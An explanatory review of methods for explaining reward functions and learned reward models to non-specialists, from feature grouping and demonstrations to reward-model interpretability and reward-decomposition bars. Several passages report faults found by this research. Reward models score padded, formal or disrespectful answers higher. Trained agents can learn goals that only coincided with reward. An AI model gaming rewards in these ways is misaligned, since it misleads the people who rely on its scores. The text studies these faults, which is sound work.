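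Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these two quantities predict how real readers respond. They recruited 51 people online for a task on a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward, and 47 for a task in which coloured samples had different rewards. Participants saw a coloured map that sorted the squares or samples into between one and eight groups. Some maps grouped them by reward, and others by something less relevant, such as a square's column. Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most, and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Each person did this for two reward functions, one that varied smoothly and one with abrupt changes.

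The table shows the correlations. These run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Reward function | Error and correct ranking | Error and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, abrupt | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

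People had a worse understanding of which features mattered when the maps had more error. Part of this is unavoidable, since nobody can rank two squares that have the same colour on the map. The results for workload are weaker. Only one of the four correlations was significant, although the relationship was significant in both tasks in an analysis that combined the two reward functions and allowed for differences between people.

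The paths matter most to someone who needs to predict an agent, and here the two tasks differed. On the grid, participants saw the rewards on the same squares where they drew their path. In the colour task, they had to read a separate chart and apply it to the grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the weak result may be due to this extra step and to lucky guesses by people whose chart contained no useful information. For the delivery robot, this is a reason to print the costs on a floor plan instead of in a list.

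With this method, a designer decides how much workload the reader can accept, finds the corresponding complexity, and chooses the groups with the least error at that level. But the exact calculation becomes slow for large problems and requires the true reward function. The study also didn't compare the program's groups with groups made by a person, so it doesn't show that the program chooses better ones.

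### Choosing demonstrations that teach the reward

A few well-chosen demonstrations can reveal far more about a reward function than many ordinary ones. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, which later appeared as a journal article in 2019, developed a way to choose them:

1. Write down many candidate reward functions with the same features and different weights, including the true one.
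2. For each available situation, work out what the agent would do under every candidate.
3. Show the situation in which the agent's real behaviour does most to separate the true candidate from the others.
4. Repeat with the candidates that are left, until another demonstration would add nothing.

Suppose the candidates for the delivery robot's fall penalty are 5, 20 and 1,000 points, and the true one is 20. At the usual 10% risk, the robot takes the long route. It would have taken the short route if the penalty were 5, so this demonstration rules out 5. When the barrier lowers the risk to 5%, the robot takes the short route, which rules out 1,000 and leaves only 20. A hundred more trips at the usual risk would not have ruled out 1,000, because the robot would take the long route with either penalty.

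This assumes that the viewer reasons perfectly. Huang and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road, where every candidate reward function produced a slightly different path. A perfect observer could identify the true reward function from one demonstration, but a person wouldn't notice that the car had steered a few centimetres further left than it would have under another candidate. They therefore tried several models of a less precise viewer. In the most successful one, a person rules out a candidate only if its path would have looked clearly different from the one they saw.

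The researchers tested the models on 191 people online and kept the results of the 161 who passed an attention check. After watching the demonstrations, participants saw six new traffic situations. In each, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence. People who saw the demonstrations from the most successful model scored significantly higher than those who saw the single demonstration meant for a perfect observer. Most of the other models did little better than that single demonstration. The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number, which made no measurable difference.

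In most of the informative situations, the car had two strategies, such as speeding up to merge in front of another car or slowing down to merge behind it. The most useful finding was that people who had seen only one strategy tended to assume that the car would always use it. When the other strategy was correct, they did worse than people who had seen neither.

The researchers then added a rule that every strategy must appear at least once, and the chosen demonstrations did significantly better than a random selection, which they hadn't done before. The evidence is weak, because the comparison used only a few dozen people and just reached significance (p = 0.049) before any correction for the number of tests. But the rule is easy to follow. For the delivery robot, it means showing the long route at the usual risk and the short route with the barrier in place. A caretaker who saw only the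 long route would probably expect the robot to take it every time.

Huang and colleagues also assumed that viewers already knew which features mattered. Someone who didn't know that the robot loses points for each step might think it took the short route for another reason, such as preferring that part of the building. A sentence naming the features should therefore come before the demonstrations.

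### Rewriting the reward in a simpler form

Some reward functions are confusing because the people who wrote them added extra points to speed up training. As the previous section explained, potential-based shaping can change every reward without changing which policy is best. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) presents a program that uses this freedom to look for the simplest reward function equivalent to the original, which people then read instead.

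The designer first has to decide what counts as simple. Jenner and Gleave try two definitions. A sparse reward function is close to zero almost everywhere, so the reader only has to look at a few events. A smooth one changes little from one step to the next, so the reader can follow the trend. For sparsity, the program adjusts the potential Φ of each state to make the average size of the rewards as small as possible, ignoring plus and minus signs:

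average of | R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

One version of the delivery robot's rewards in the previous section seemed to encourage walking. Potentials of −2, −4 and −6 at L1, L2 and L3 cancel the extra points and restore the original rewards.

But the program might go further, because an even sparser version exists. With potentials of 6 at J, 7 at L1, 8 at L2, 9 at L3 and 7 at E, every step on the long route scores 0, and so does the step from J to E. The robot gains 2 points for getting past the stairwell and loses 28 for falling in. The long route is now worth 0 and the short one 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 28 = −1, so the long route is still better by one point. This reward function is simpler on paper, but it contains no reward for deliveries on the long route, and an auditor might conclude that the robot's job was to get past stairwells. A short reward function can still be a poor explanation,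 so a person should check that the result makes sense. Jenner and Gleave recommend offering readers several simplified versions to choose from, since no single definition covers everything that makes a reward function easy to understand.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a grid of 100 squares where the agent earned 1 point for reaching a corner. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It did less well on reward functions that a separate program had learned from simulated human judgements. On the grid, these stayed noisy and hard to read even after simplification. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise reflects real errors in what the program had learned, in which case no faithful simplification could remove it. They judged all these results by looking at plots and didn't test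 whether the simpler versions help other people.

Even when two reward functions are equivalent, one may be much easier to learn from than the other. An agent trained on the original could therefore behave differently from what a reader of the simplified version would expect.

### Finding and correcting a misunderstanding

All the methods so far give everyone the same explanation. A good teacher would first find out what the person has misunderstood. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, try to automate this for people who work on a task together with a robot. Their method assumes that people act sensibly given what they think earns points, so a bad move suggests that they are missing part of the reward function. It works in five steps:

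1. Split the true reward function into its terms, and train a policy for every possible combination of them.
2. Watch the person, and find the combination whose policy best matches what they do.
3. Simulate what will happen if they carry on that way.
4. Simulate it again with each missing term added in turn, and pick the term that improves the result most.
5. If the improvement justifies an interruption, tell the person what will go wrong and which term they have overlooked.

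A new employee steering the delivery robot by remote control might keep choosing the short route. Someone who knew about steps and deliveries but not the fall penalty would do this, because the short route would seem to be worth 7 and the long one 6. Including the penalty makes the long route the better choice, so the program would warn the employee that the robot could fall into the stairwell on the short route and lose 20 points.

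The employee may know the penalty but not realise that the risk is as high as 10%. The method can't detect this, because it attributes every mistake to the reward function. It also can't detect a term that someone has imagined, such as a penalty for noise. It quickly becomes impractical as the number of terms grows, since three terms require eight policies and twenty require more than a million.

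Tabrez and colleagues tested the method on 26 people who played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The players placed coloured blocks on a shared board under two rules, one about repeated colours in a row and one about neighbouring blocks. When a player picked up a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot interrupted. For ten players it said only that the move would lead to failure, and for another ten it also named the rule the move would break. The other six never made such a mistake.

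Eight of the ten players who received no reason ended up with a game that could no longer be solved, compared with two of the ten who received one. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Several players who received no reason wrote that they hadn't believed the robot, and their group rated it as less helpful than the other group did.

This is good evidence for giving a reason with a warning, but not for the rest of the method. Both groups received warnings from the same program, so the comparison can't show whether the program identified misunderstandings correctly. The researchers had also taught everyone the rules and checked their understanding with practice puzzles, so the players' mistakes may have come from not looking far enough ahead rather than from not knowing a rule. All the players had a background in science, technology,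 engineering or mathematics, and most were familiar with robots, so non-specialists might respond differently.

A robot's reward function can have a gap when a program works it out from people's demonstrations and the people forget to demonstrate something they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances, the person may not mind the distance, or may have been concentrating on the mug. The program looks for features that vary like this, names one that it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

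Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions of the request. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it, so that people could look for the fault themselves. In the third, it named the feature. The researchers had chosen the feature in advance, so the explanation was always right, which a real system couldn't guarantee.

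The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores among the test paths. The average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 with no guidance and −0.016 after the robot's own attempt. Naming the feature worked significantly better than both alternatives, but the gain was only about 2% of the scale.

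Most of that gain came from how the program used the demonstrations. When people knew which feature was in question, the program could assume they had paid attention to it and give that part of the demonstration more weight. Without the extra weight, the same demonstrations produced a change of −0.017, about as bad as the alternatives. When Merker and colleagues applied the extra weight to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature still changed what people did. They mostly reported concentrating on it, while people who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem.

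The explanation didn't make the work noticeably easier. Average workload was 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot's attempt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). People had to guide the same arm through the same movement in every version, which may have hidden any reduction in mental effort. Five people liked the explanation best, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred watching said it was easier to correct a path they could see.

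## Explaining a reward function learned from human ratings

Nobody can list everything that makes a good answer to every question a person might ask a chatbot. Developers of language models, the systems that produce a chatbot's text, therefore train a neural network to learn the reward function from human judgements. This network, called a reward model, takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The language model is the agent, and training shifts its policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

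### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure. Developers write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Paid raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The network then learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the other, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

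probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose somebody asks a building's chatbot where their parcel is. Answer A is "The robot is on the second floor and should reach you in about five minutes", and answer B is "Your parcel is on its way". If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% probability that the rater chooses A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During training, the program compares this probability with the rater's actual choice and adjusts the network's parameters to make that choice more likely. The adjustment is larger if the rater chose B, because the network had given B a probability of only 27%.

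If we add 100 to every score, A scores 102 and B scores 101, but the gap is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. We can't tell from the raters' choices which set of scores is right, and the language model would learn the same behaviour from either. Since raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the program could add 100 to the scores for one prompt, subtract 50 for another, and still predict the same choices. So the choices alone give us no basis for comparing a score of 2 for a parcel answer with a score of 5 for a recipe.

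Real scores vary in this way. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the same one-word answers to the same question. The average score was 16.6 from one model and −30.4 from another. So a non-specialist learns nothing about an answer from hearing that it scored 2. The 73% is easier to understand, but it is only an estimate of how likely a rater is to choose A, not how likely A is to be true.

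### Why a reward model needs different explanations

Showing people every feature and weight worked well in Sanneman and Shah's experiment, but a reward model has no list of features and weights to show. The ten models that Christian and colleagues studied have between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and no single parameter is a weight for politeness or accuracy. Without a list of features, a designer has no features to group and no short list of candidate reward functions to use when choosing demonstrations.

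A reward model's inputs make it as hard to explain as its parameters do. Jenner and Gleave could plot the reward for every square of their grid, but for a reward model each input is a whole text. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. An explanation therefore has to show a few texts or describe what the high-scoring ones have in common.

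### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

There are few enough one-token answers to score them all. Christian and colleagues ranked every token in each reward model's vocabulary by its score as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Anyone can read the top and bottom of such a list, and these differed a great deal between models. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Another from the same developer put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The first model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code.

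Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. To see whether people would do the same, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had compared more than 7,000 things, people and concepts in pairs. "Black people" came about 200th in the visitors' ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models'. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so the models learn to give the words themselves low scores. The visitors were not a representative sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

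The models' rankings also differed from each other. The average correlation was 0.55 between two models' rankings and 0.29 between a model's ranking and the website visitors'. An explanation of one reward model therefore can't be used for another, even if the developers had similar aims.

Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, and code fragments scored badly on both, so changing the word did not simply reverse the ranking. A reader who saw only the "greatest" list could easily misjudge how the model scores answers to the "worst" question.

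Few people ask a chatbot for one-word answers, and it isn't clear how much these oddities affect language models trained with such scores. The researchers also used a search program to find longer answers with extreme scores, but many of the results were ungrammatical strings that a chatbot would be unlikely to produce. The method is good at exposing faults nobody thought to look for, but poor at explaining why one ordinary answer scored higher than another.

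### Changing one property of an answer

To explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, it makes more sense to edit the two answers. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, listed 15 properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and length. For each property, a language model found the relevant words in an answer and rewrote the text around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse or the lower-scoring one better. The reward model then scored the new version. If the order of the two answers flipped, the property mattered to the comparison.

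In the parcel example, suppose that A's score falls from 2 to 0.7 without the arrival time, and from 2 to 1.8 when the wording is curt, while B still scores 1. We can then explain that A scored higher because it gave a time, and would still have scored higher if it had been less polite. People can understand this without knowing what a point means. But removing the time also shortens the answer, and the reward model may have responded to the length instead. Each rewrite has to change only one thing, which is difficult in ordinary prose.

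Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models on three sets of comparisons. They could flip the order of the two answers by editing either one in 80% of comparisons about helpfulness and 69% of those about harmlessness, but in only 33% of a set with much longer answers. Counting how often changing each property flips the order, over hundreds of comparisons, summarizes the whole reward model. One of the three models was especially sensitive to harmful content. It was also the only one trained on that kind of data, which suggests that the method detects real differences.

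The edits also revealed faults in the reward model. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, the model rightly gave the higher score to an answer that avoided helping. But it scored that answer even higher when it was rewritten to be disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found similar faults in two larger models.

A list of 15 properties can't reveal a preference that isn't on it, so He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) trained a language model to propose explanations, such as "restates details from the user's question". They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. They then trained the model to write more explanations like those that had passed.

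On one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's statements passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, and 21% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The best results on two other reward models were 41% and 45%. This is clear progress, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. All of them were fluent, so a non-specialist could not tell the good ones from the bad. Anyone showing such explanations to the public should run both tests first and leave out those that fail.

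He et al. also used the explainer to find six habits that can raise a score without improving the answer, including padding, formal wording and precise-sounding margins of error. They retrained the reward models on examples in which the worse answer had one of these habits. One model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

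### Recovering principles from the raters' choices

Another approach is to look at the choices that the reward model learned from. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of choices into a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution:

1. Show a language model each pair of answers with the rater's choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
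2. Group principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one from each group.
4. For every pair, ask a language model which answer each principle favours, if it applies at all.
5. Keep the principles that agree with the raters most often.

As a check, a language model then uses the principles to predict choices it hasn't seen. On a standard set of human choices, this worked about as well as asking the model for the better answer without any principles. We can learn little about the principles from this result, because the model already shared most of the raters' tastes. So Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice. The model then agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without principles, but with 66% when given principles recovered from 65 examples. The principles must therefore have contained information about the data, although the model still got about a third of the choices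 wrong.

A principle can fit the raters' choices without being the reason for them. In the same dataset, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to. The raters may have liked lists, or the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. Findeis and colleagues add that different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, much as many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

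Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the texts instead of a language model's guesses. Their program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then names each difference from examples, and the researchers discard names that fail when tested on new pairs. They then calculate how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being preferred, adjusting for length.

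The results are easy to read. On LMArena, a public website where people choose between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues found that voters often preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals. Raters in another dataset instead tended to mark down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

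Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a principle that is easy to read. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Judging by the examples, this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Without seeing those examples, a reader might think that the raters didn't care about the environment, even though three quarters of them described themselves as politically left-leaning or in the centre. Each principle should therefore come with two or three of the pairs behind it.

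Both methods describe the raters' choices, not the reward model, which may learn something else from them. Movva and colleagues provide some evidence that the two are connected. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most clearly went against refusals, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. But the named differences didn't capture everything the reward model had learned. In predicting choices, they achieved only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

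These methods are also useful when developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, as some do. The raters' choices are then the only record of what the training rewarded.

### Scoring named properties separately

Developers can also build a reward model that is easier to explain from the start. Instead of one number, it gives separate scores for properties such as correctness, relevance and length, and a second step combines them, often as a weighted sum. With invented numbers, the parcel answers might look like this:

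| Answer | Points from helpfulness | Points from politeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A scores slightly lower on politeness but clearly higher on helpfulness. This breakdown restores the features and weights that a handwritten reward function has, so the same methods for describing them, including grouping, work again.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a model with 50 properties that a program found. On one set of human choices, the largest positive weights went to "includes educational content" (0.283) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). On another set, the largest went to "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" (0.217). An auditor could read either list in a few minutes and ask, for example, whether surprise should be rewarded.

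The list doesn't show how the model arrives at each score. Jiang and colleagues point out that a separate score for helpfulness doesn't explain why an answer received it. In the table, the 1.5 comes from a neural network as opaque as the one that would have produced the total. The names may also be less reliable than they look. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has too many features for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o describes each feature after reading texts that activate it.

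A reward model that scores several qualities separately can still give strange results. ArmoRM, one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues examined, works this way. When they asked for the greatest thing, person or concept ever, it ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics, art and music, first out of thousands of answers.

### Whether non-specialists understand the descriptions

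Most of this research tests whether a description is accurate, not whether an ordinary reader can use it. In work by He and colleagues, a language model rated the quality of the explanations. Movva and colleagues asked three machine learning researchers, who found all 47 differences they checked interpretable and 41 of them helpful. That is encouraging, but machine learning researchers are less likely than ordinary readers to struggle with these descriptions.

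*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations on the people they concern, although the system it describes learns one person's preferences instead of scoring a chatbot's answers. In two experiments, 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. The system turned what it inferred from each choice into short statements about what the person likes, based on properties such as a film's emotional depth. Participants could remove or correct these statements. Their corrections made the system's predictions of later choices more accurate, and in direct comparisons people preferred the system's profiles.

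So people can work with a learned preference model when it is presented as sentences they can edit. These people had an advantage, though, because they were checking statements about their own taste. A patient who reads that a medical chatbot's reward model scores confident wording higher has nothing comparable to check that statement against. Two answers that differ only in confidence, with the higher-scoring one marked, would at least show the patient what the statement means. The patient could then guess which answer scores higher in a few new pairs, which would show whether they had understood.

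### What developers' published principles describe

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out in ordinary prose how each company wants its models to behave, so they are much easier to read than anything a reward model produces. They are a good place to start for a non-specialist who wants to know what a chatbot's developers were aiming for. But they don't describe the reward model or the policy that came out of training.

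The word "constitution" can be confusing because it refers to two different things. Findeis and colleagues infer a constitution from choices that raters have already made, so it can include preferences nobody would defend, such as a preference for padded answers. A developer, by contrast, writes a constitution beforehand, using principles they would defend. In constitutional AI, the training method from which Findeis and colleagues took the name, a language model judges answers using written principles and its judgements become training data, so the principles can shape the rewards without being the reward function.

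Several steps separate the document from the chatbot's behaviour, and each can change the result. Raters, human or machine, have to interpret the principles. The reward model learns from a limited number of their judgements and may learn to reward length or tone. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores and, like the CoinRun agents, may learn something that coincided with reward only in training.

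An auditor can use the document as a list of claims to test. For an instruction not to flatter users, the auditor can take a hundred answers, add flattery to each without changing anything else, and count how often the reward model's score goes up. To test the finished chatbot, the auditor would ask it questions that invite flattery. The first test requires access to the reward model, which outsiders rarely have. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released one.

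## Explaining a choice by comparing the alternatives

People who know what earns a system points may still be puzzled by a particular thing it does. A caretaker who sees the delivery robot set off on the long route wants to know why it didn't take the short one. The answer is in the robot's own numbers: the long route is worth 6 points and the short one 5.

This is true, but it doesn't explain the choice. The robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so anyone who sees it go the long way can already work out that the long route has the higher number. The same sentence, with different numbers, would fit every choice the robot makes. The one-point gap could come from a stairwell, a slippery floor or a bonus for passing reception, and the caretaker can't tell which. A useful comparison has to replace the two totals with something people recognise.

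### Splitting the totals into named parts

Most reward functions add up points of several kinds. The delivery robot's points come from deliveries, time and falls. If R_c(s, a) stands for the points of kind c that the agent receives for a step, then

R(s, a) = sum of R_c(s, a) over all kinds c

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value in the same way. The return is a sum of rewards, so we can sort it by kind and add up each kind separately. A Q-value is an average return, and the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when the kinds depend on one another, as they do here, since a robot that falls can't deliver its parcel. Therefore

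Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all kinds c

Each Q_c(s, a) is a Q-value that counts only points of kind c. These Q-values must all assume the same policy. If we took the fall points from a robot designed only to avoid falls and the delivery points from one designed only to make deliveries, the total might not describe any real robot.

For the delivery robot at junction J, the parts are:

| Route | Delivery | Time | Falls | Total |
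|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Short | +9 | −2 | −2 | 5 |

Designers can draw these as a bar chart with one group of bars for each route. The long route has a bar of 10 for delivery, a bar of 4 pointing down for time, and nothing for falls. The short route has a bar of 9 for delivery and two bars of 2 pointing down, one for time and one for falls. The caretaker can see that the robot gives up two points of time to save two points of falls. Those cancel out, so the robot chooses the long route because its delivery bar is one point higher.

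Like the totals, each bar is an average, so it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. A 1% chance of losing 200 points would also give a fall bar of −2, but a robot on the short route would fall a tenth as often. The delivery bar would then be 9.9 and the short route would be worth 5.9, so the robot would still go the long way. Anyone who needs to know how often robots fall should be given that figure with the bars.

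The designers have to name the kinds of reward first and then train the agent to predict each one, because an agent that learned to predict only the total reward can't break it down by kind. They can use either a separate network for each kind or one network with several outputs.

### What students learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants were familiar with this kind of task, since 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

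The agent played a simplified game of this type. On each map it had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies. Its Q-values had six parts, which covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate network predicted each part.

After a 20-minute tutorial, participants predicted what the agent would attack at each of 14 decision points and gave a reason. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did and any explanation assigned to their group. The control group saw only the action and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. A third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored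 the descriptions against a list of concepts.

Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). Anderson and colleagues also pooled everyone who had seen bars, with or without saliency maps, and found that this group scored significantly better than everyone else (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .0858). But the pooled groups include the people who saw both, so this can't show that bars are enough on their own.

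People learned different things from the bars and the saliency maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars, as had 9 of the 13 who realised that it looks ahead to future points. Saliency maps seemed to help more with noticing that the agent took more reckless actions near the end of its life, when its health was low. Ten of the 15 people who described this had seen the maps.

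No group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the session, and which explanation helped depended on the situation. At four of the decision points, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve the results. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. In one of these cases, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health was central to that decision, and Anderson and colleagues think people needed the saliency maps to notice it.

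People who saw both explanations, the maps and the bars, were sometimes overloaded. At three decision points they made the worst predictions of any group, and the control group made the best. At one of these points, a control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's health, then which objects were friends, then how strong the enemies were, and predicted wrongly. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, seeing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what maps alone and bars alone added.

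So the people who could best describe the agent also struggled most to use what they had seen. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them can ignore them. Participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so the bars could help only if they taught something that carried over to the next map. That is a harder test than making sense of the choice the bars describe.

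### A fault that showed up in the bars

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. They found this odd. After training, the agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option, so the prediction was unfounded.

The cause was the training method, called SARSA. For each kind of reward, it corrects the old estimate after every step:

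Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α( r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) )

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. Q-learning would use the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent did. SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes, which during training is sometimes random. In this experiment the share of random actions fell only from 90% to 10%, so the agent kept attacking allies by accident, and its estimates included the reward it would lose by doing so again. The random actions stopped when training ended, but the estimates still included those losses.

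The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. At E, beside the stairwell, it can go ahead or turn into the stairwell. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it will turn into the stairwell on 5% of its visits. The fall bar for the short route then becomes

0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−20) = −2.9

instead of −2. Almost a point of the bar now comes from a mistake the robot will never make after training. The bar would still be an accurate picture of what the robot expects, but the expectation itself would be wrong.

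This is a good argument for showing the parts, because a single Q-value would have hidden the problem. But the bars didn't show the cause. One participant thought the agent was worried about a future map with only friendly forts, a reasonable guess for someone unfamiliar with SARSA. Only eight people, about one in eight of those who saw the bars, noticed the problem, so a designer shouldn't count on users to find faults this way.

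### Working out an agent's priorities

Other studies used the bars to show an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two, one with a driving simulator and one with the video game Ms. Pacman. After exclusions, the first had 127 participants and the second had 159, all recruited online.

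For each game, the researchers trained several agents with different priorities. One driving agent, the Good Citizen, earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Another, called Fast and Furious, earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. Participants saw examples of each agent's behaviour and were asked to say which of two rewards it prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

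Half the groups saw short videos, and the other half saw still images with reward bars. Within each half, one group saw situations sampled at random from the agent's runs. The other saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for moments when the choice of action matters a lot.

In both games, people who saw bars identified the priorities significantly better than people who saw either kind of video (p between .014 and .018 for driving, and below .001 for Ms. Pacman). The choice of situations made less difference. It helped people who saw videos of Ms. Pacman but not those who saw videos of driving, and had no significant overall effect on people who saw bars.

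Selecting the situations may have helped with close calls. When asked whether the agent Fast and Furious gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes, 55% of people who saw bars with selected situations answered correctly, compared with 44% who saw bars with random ones. With videos, the figures were 26% for selected situations and 18% for random ones. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so even the best group was far from reliable.

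The Ms. Pacman agents also show why a list of rewards may not be enough. An ordinary pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5, and a ghost at least 20 when Pacman can eat it. An agent trained on these rewards concentrates on ordinary pills because the maze has so many of them, although anyone who read the list would expect it to hunt ghosts. Reward bars account for the number of pills because they add up everything the agent expects to collect.

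Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have favored the bars. It asked which kind of reward mattered most to the agent, and the bars came close to displaying the answer. The groups with bars also saw still images instead of videos, so the bars were not the only difference between them and the other groups. The results show that bars help people find out an agent's priorities, but they give less evidence of whether people could predict its next move.

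People's own opinions were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. In the driving study, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In the Ms. Pacman study, people were about as satisfied with selected videos as with bars, although they did much better with bars.

Splitting up the reward didn't seem to make the agents perform worse. In the driving simulator, Septon and colleagues compared an agent that learned the parts of the reward separately with one that learned only the total, and their average rewards were in the same range. Unlike explanations fitted to an agent afterwards, the bars show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice, so they can't show a reason that played no part in it.

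### Giving the chance of success

Reward bars still use points, which mean little to someone who has never seen the reward function. Percentages are more familiar, so the delivery robot could report that the long route has a 100% chance of reaching the goal and the short one 90%.

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to estimate the chance that an action leads to success. One is to record past runs and count how often the action led to success. This is accurate once there are enough runs, but it takes a lot of memory. Another is to learn the chance in the same way the agent learns a Q-value, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is then exactly the chance of success.

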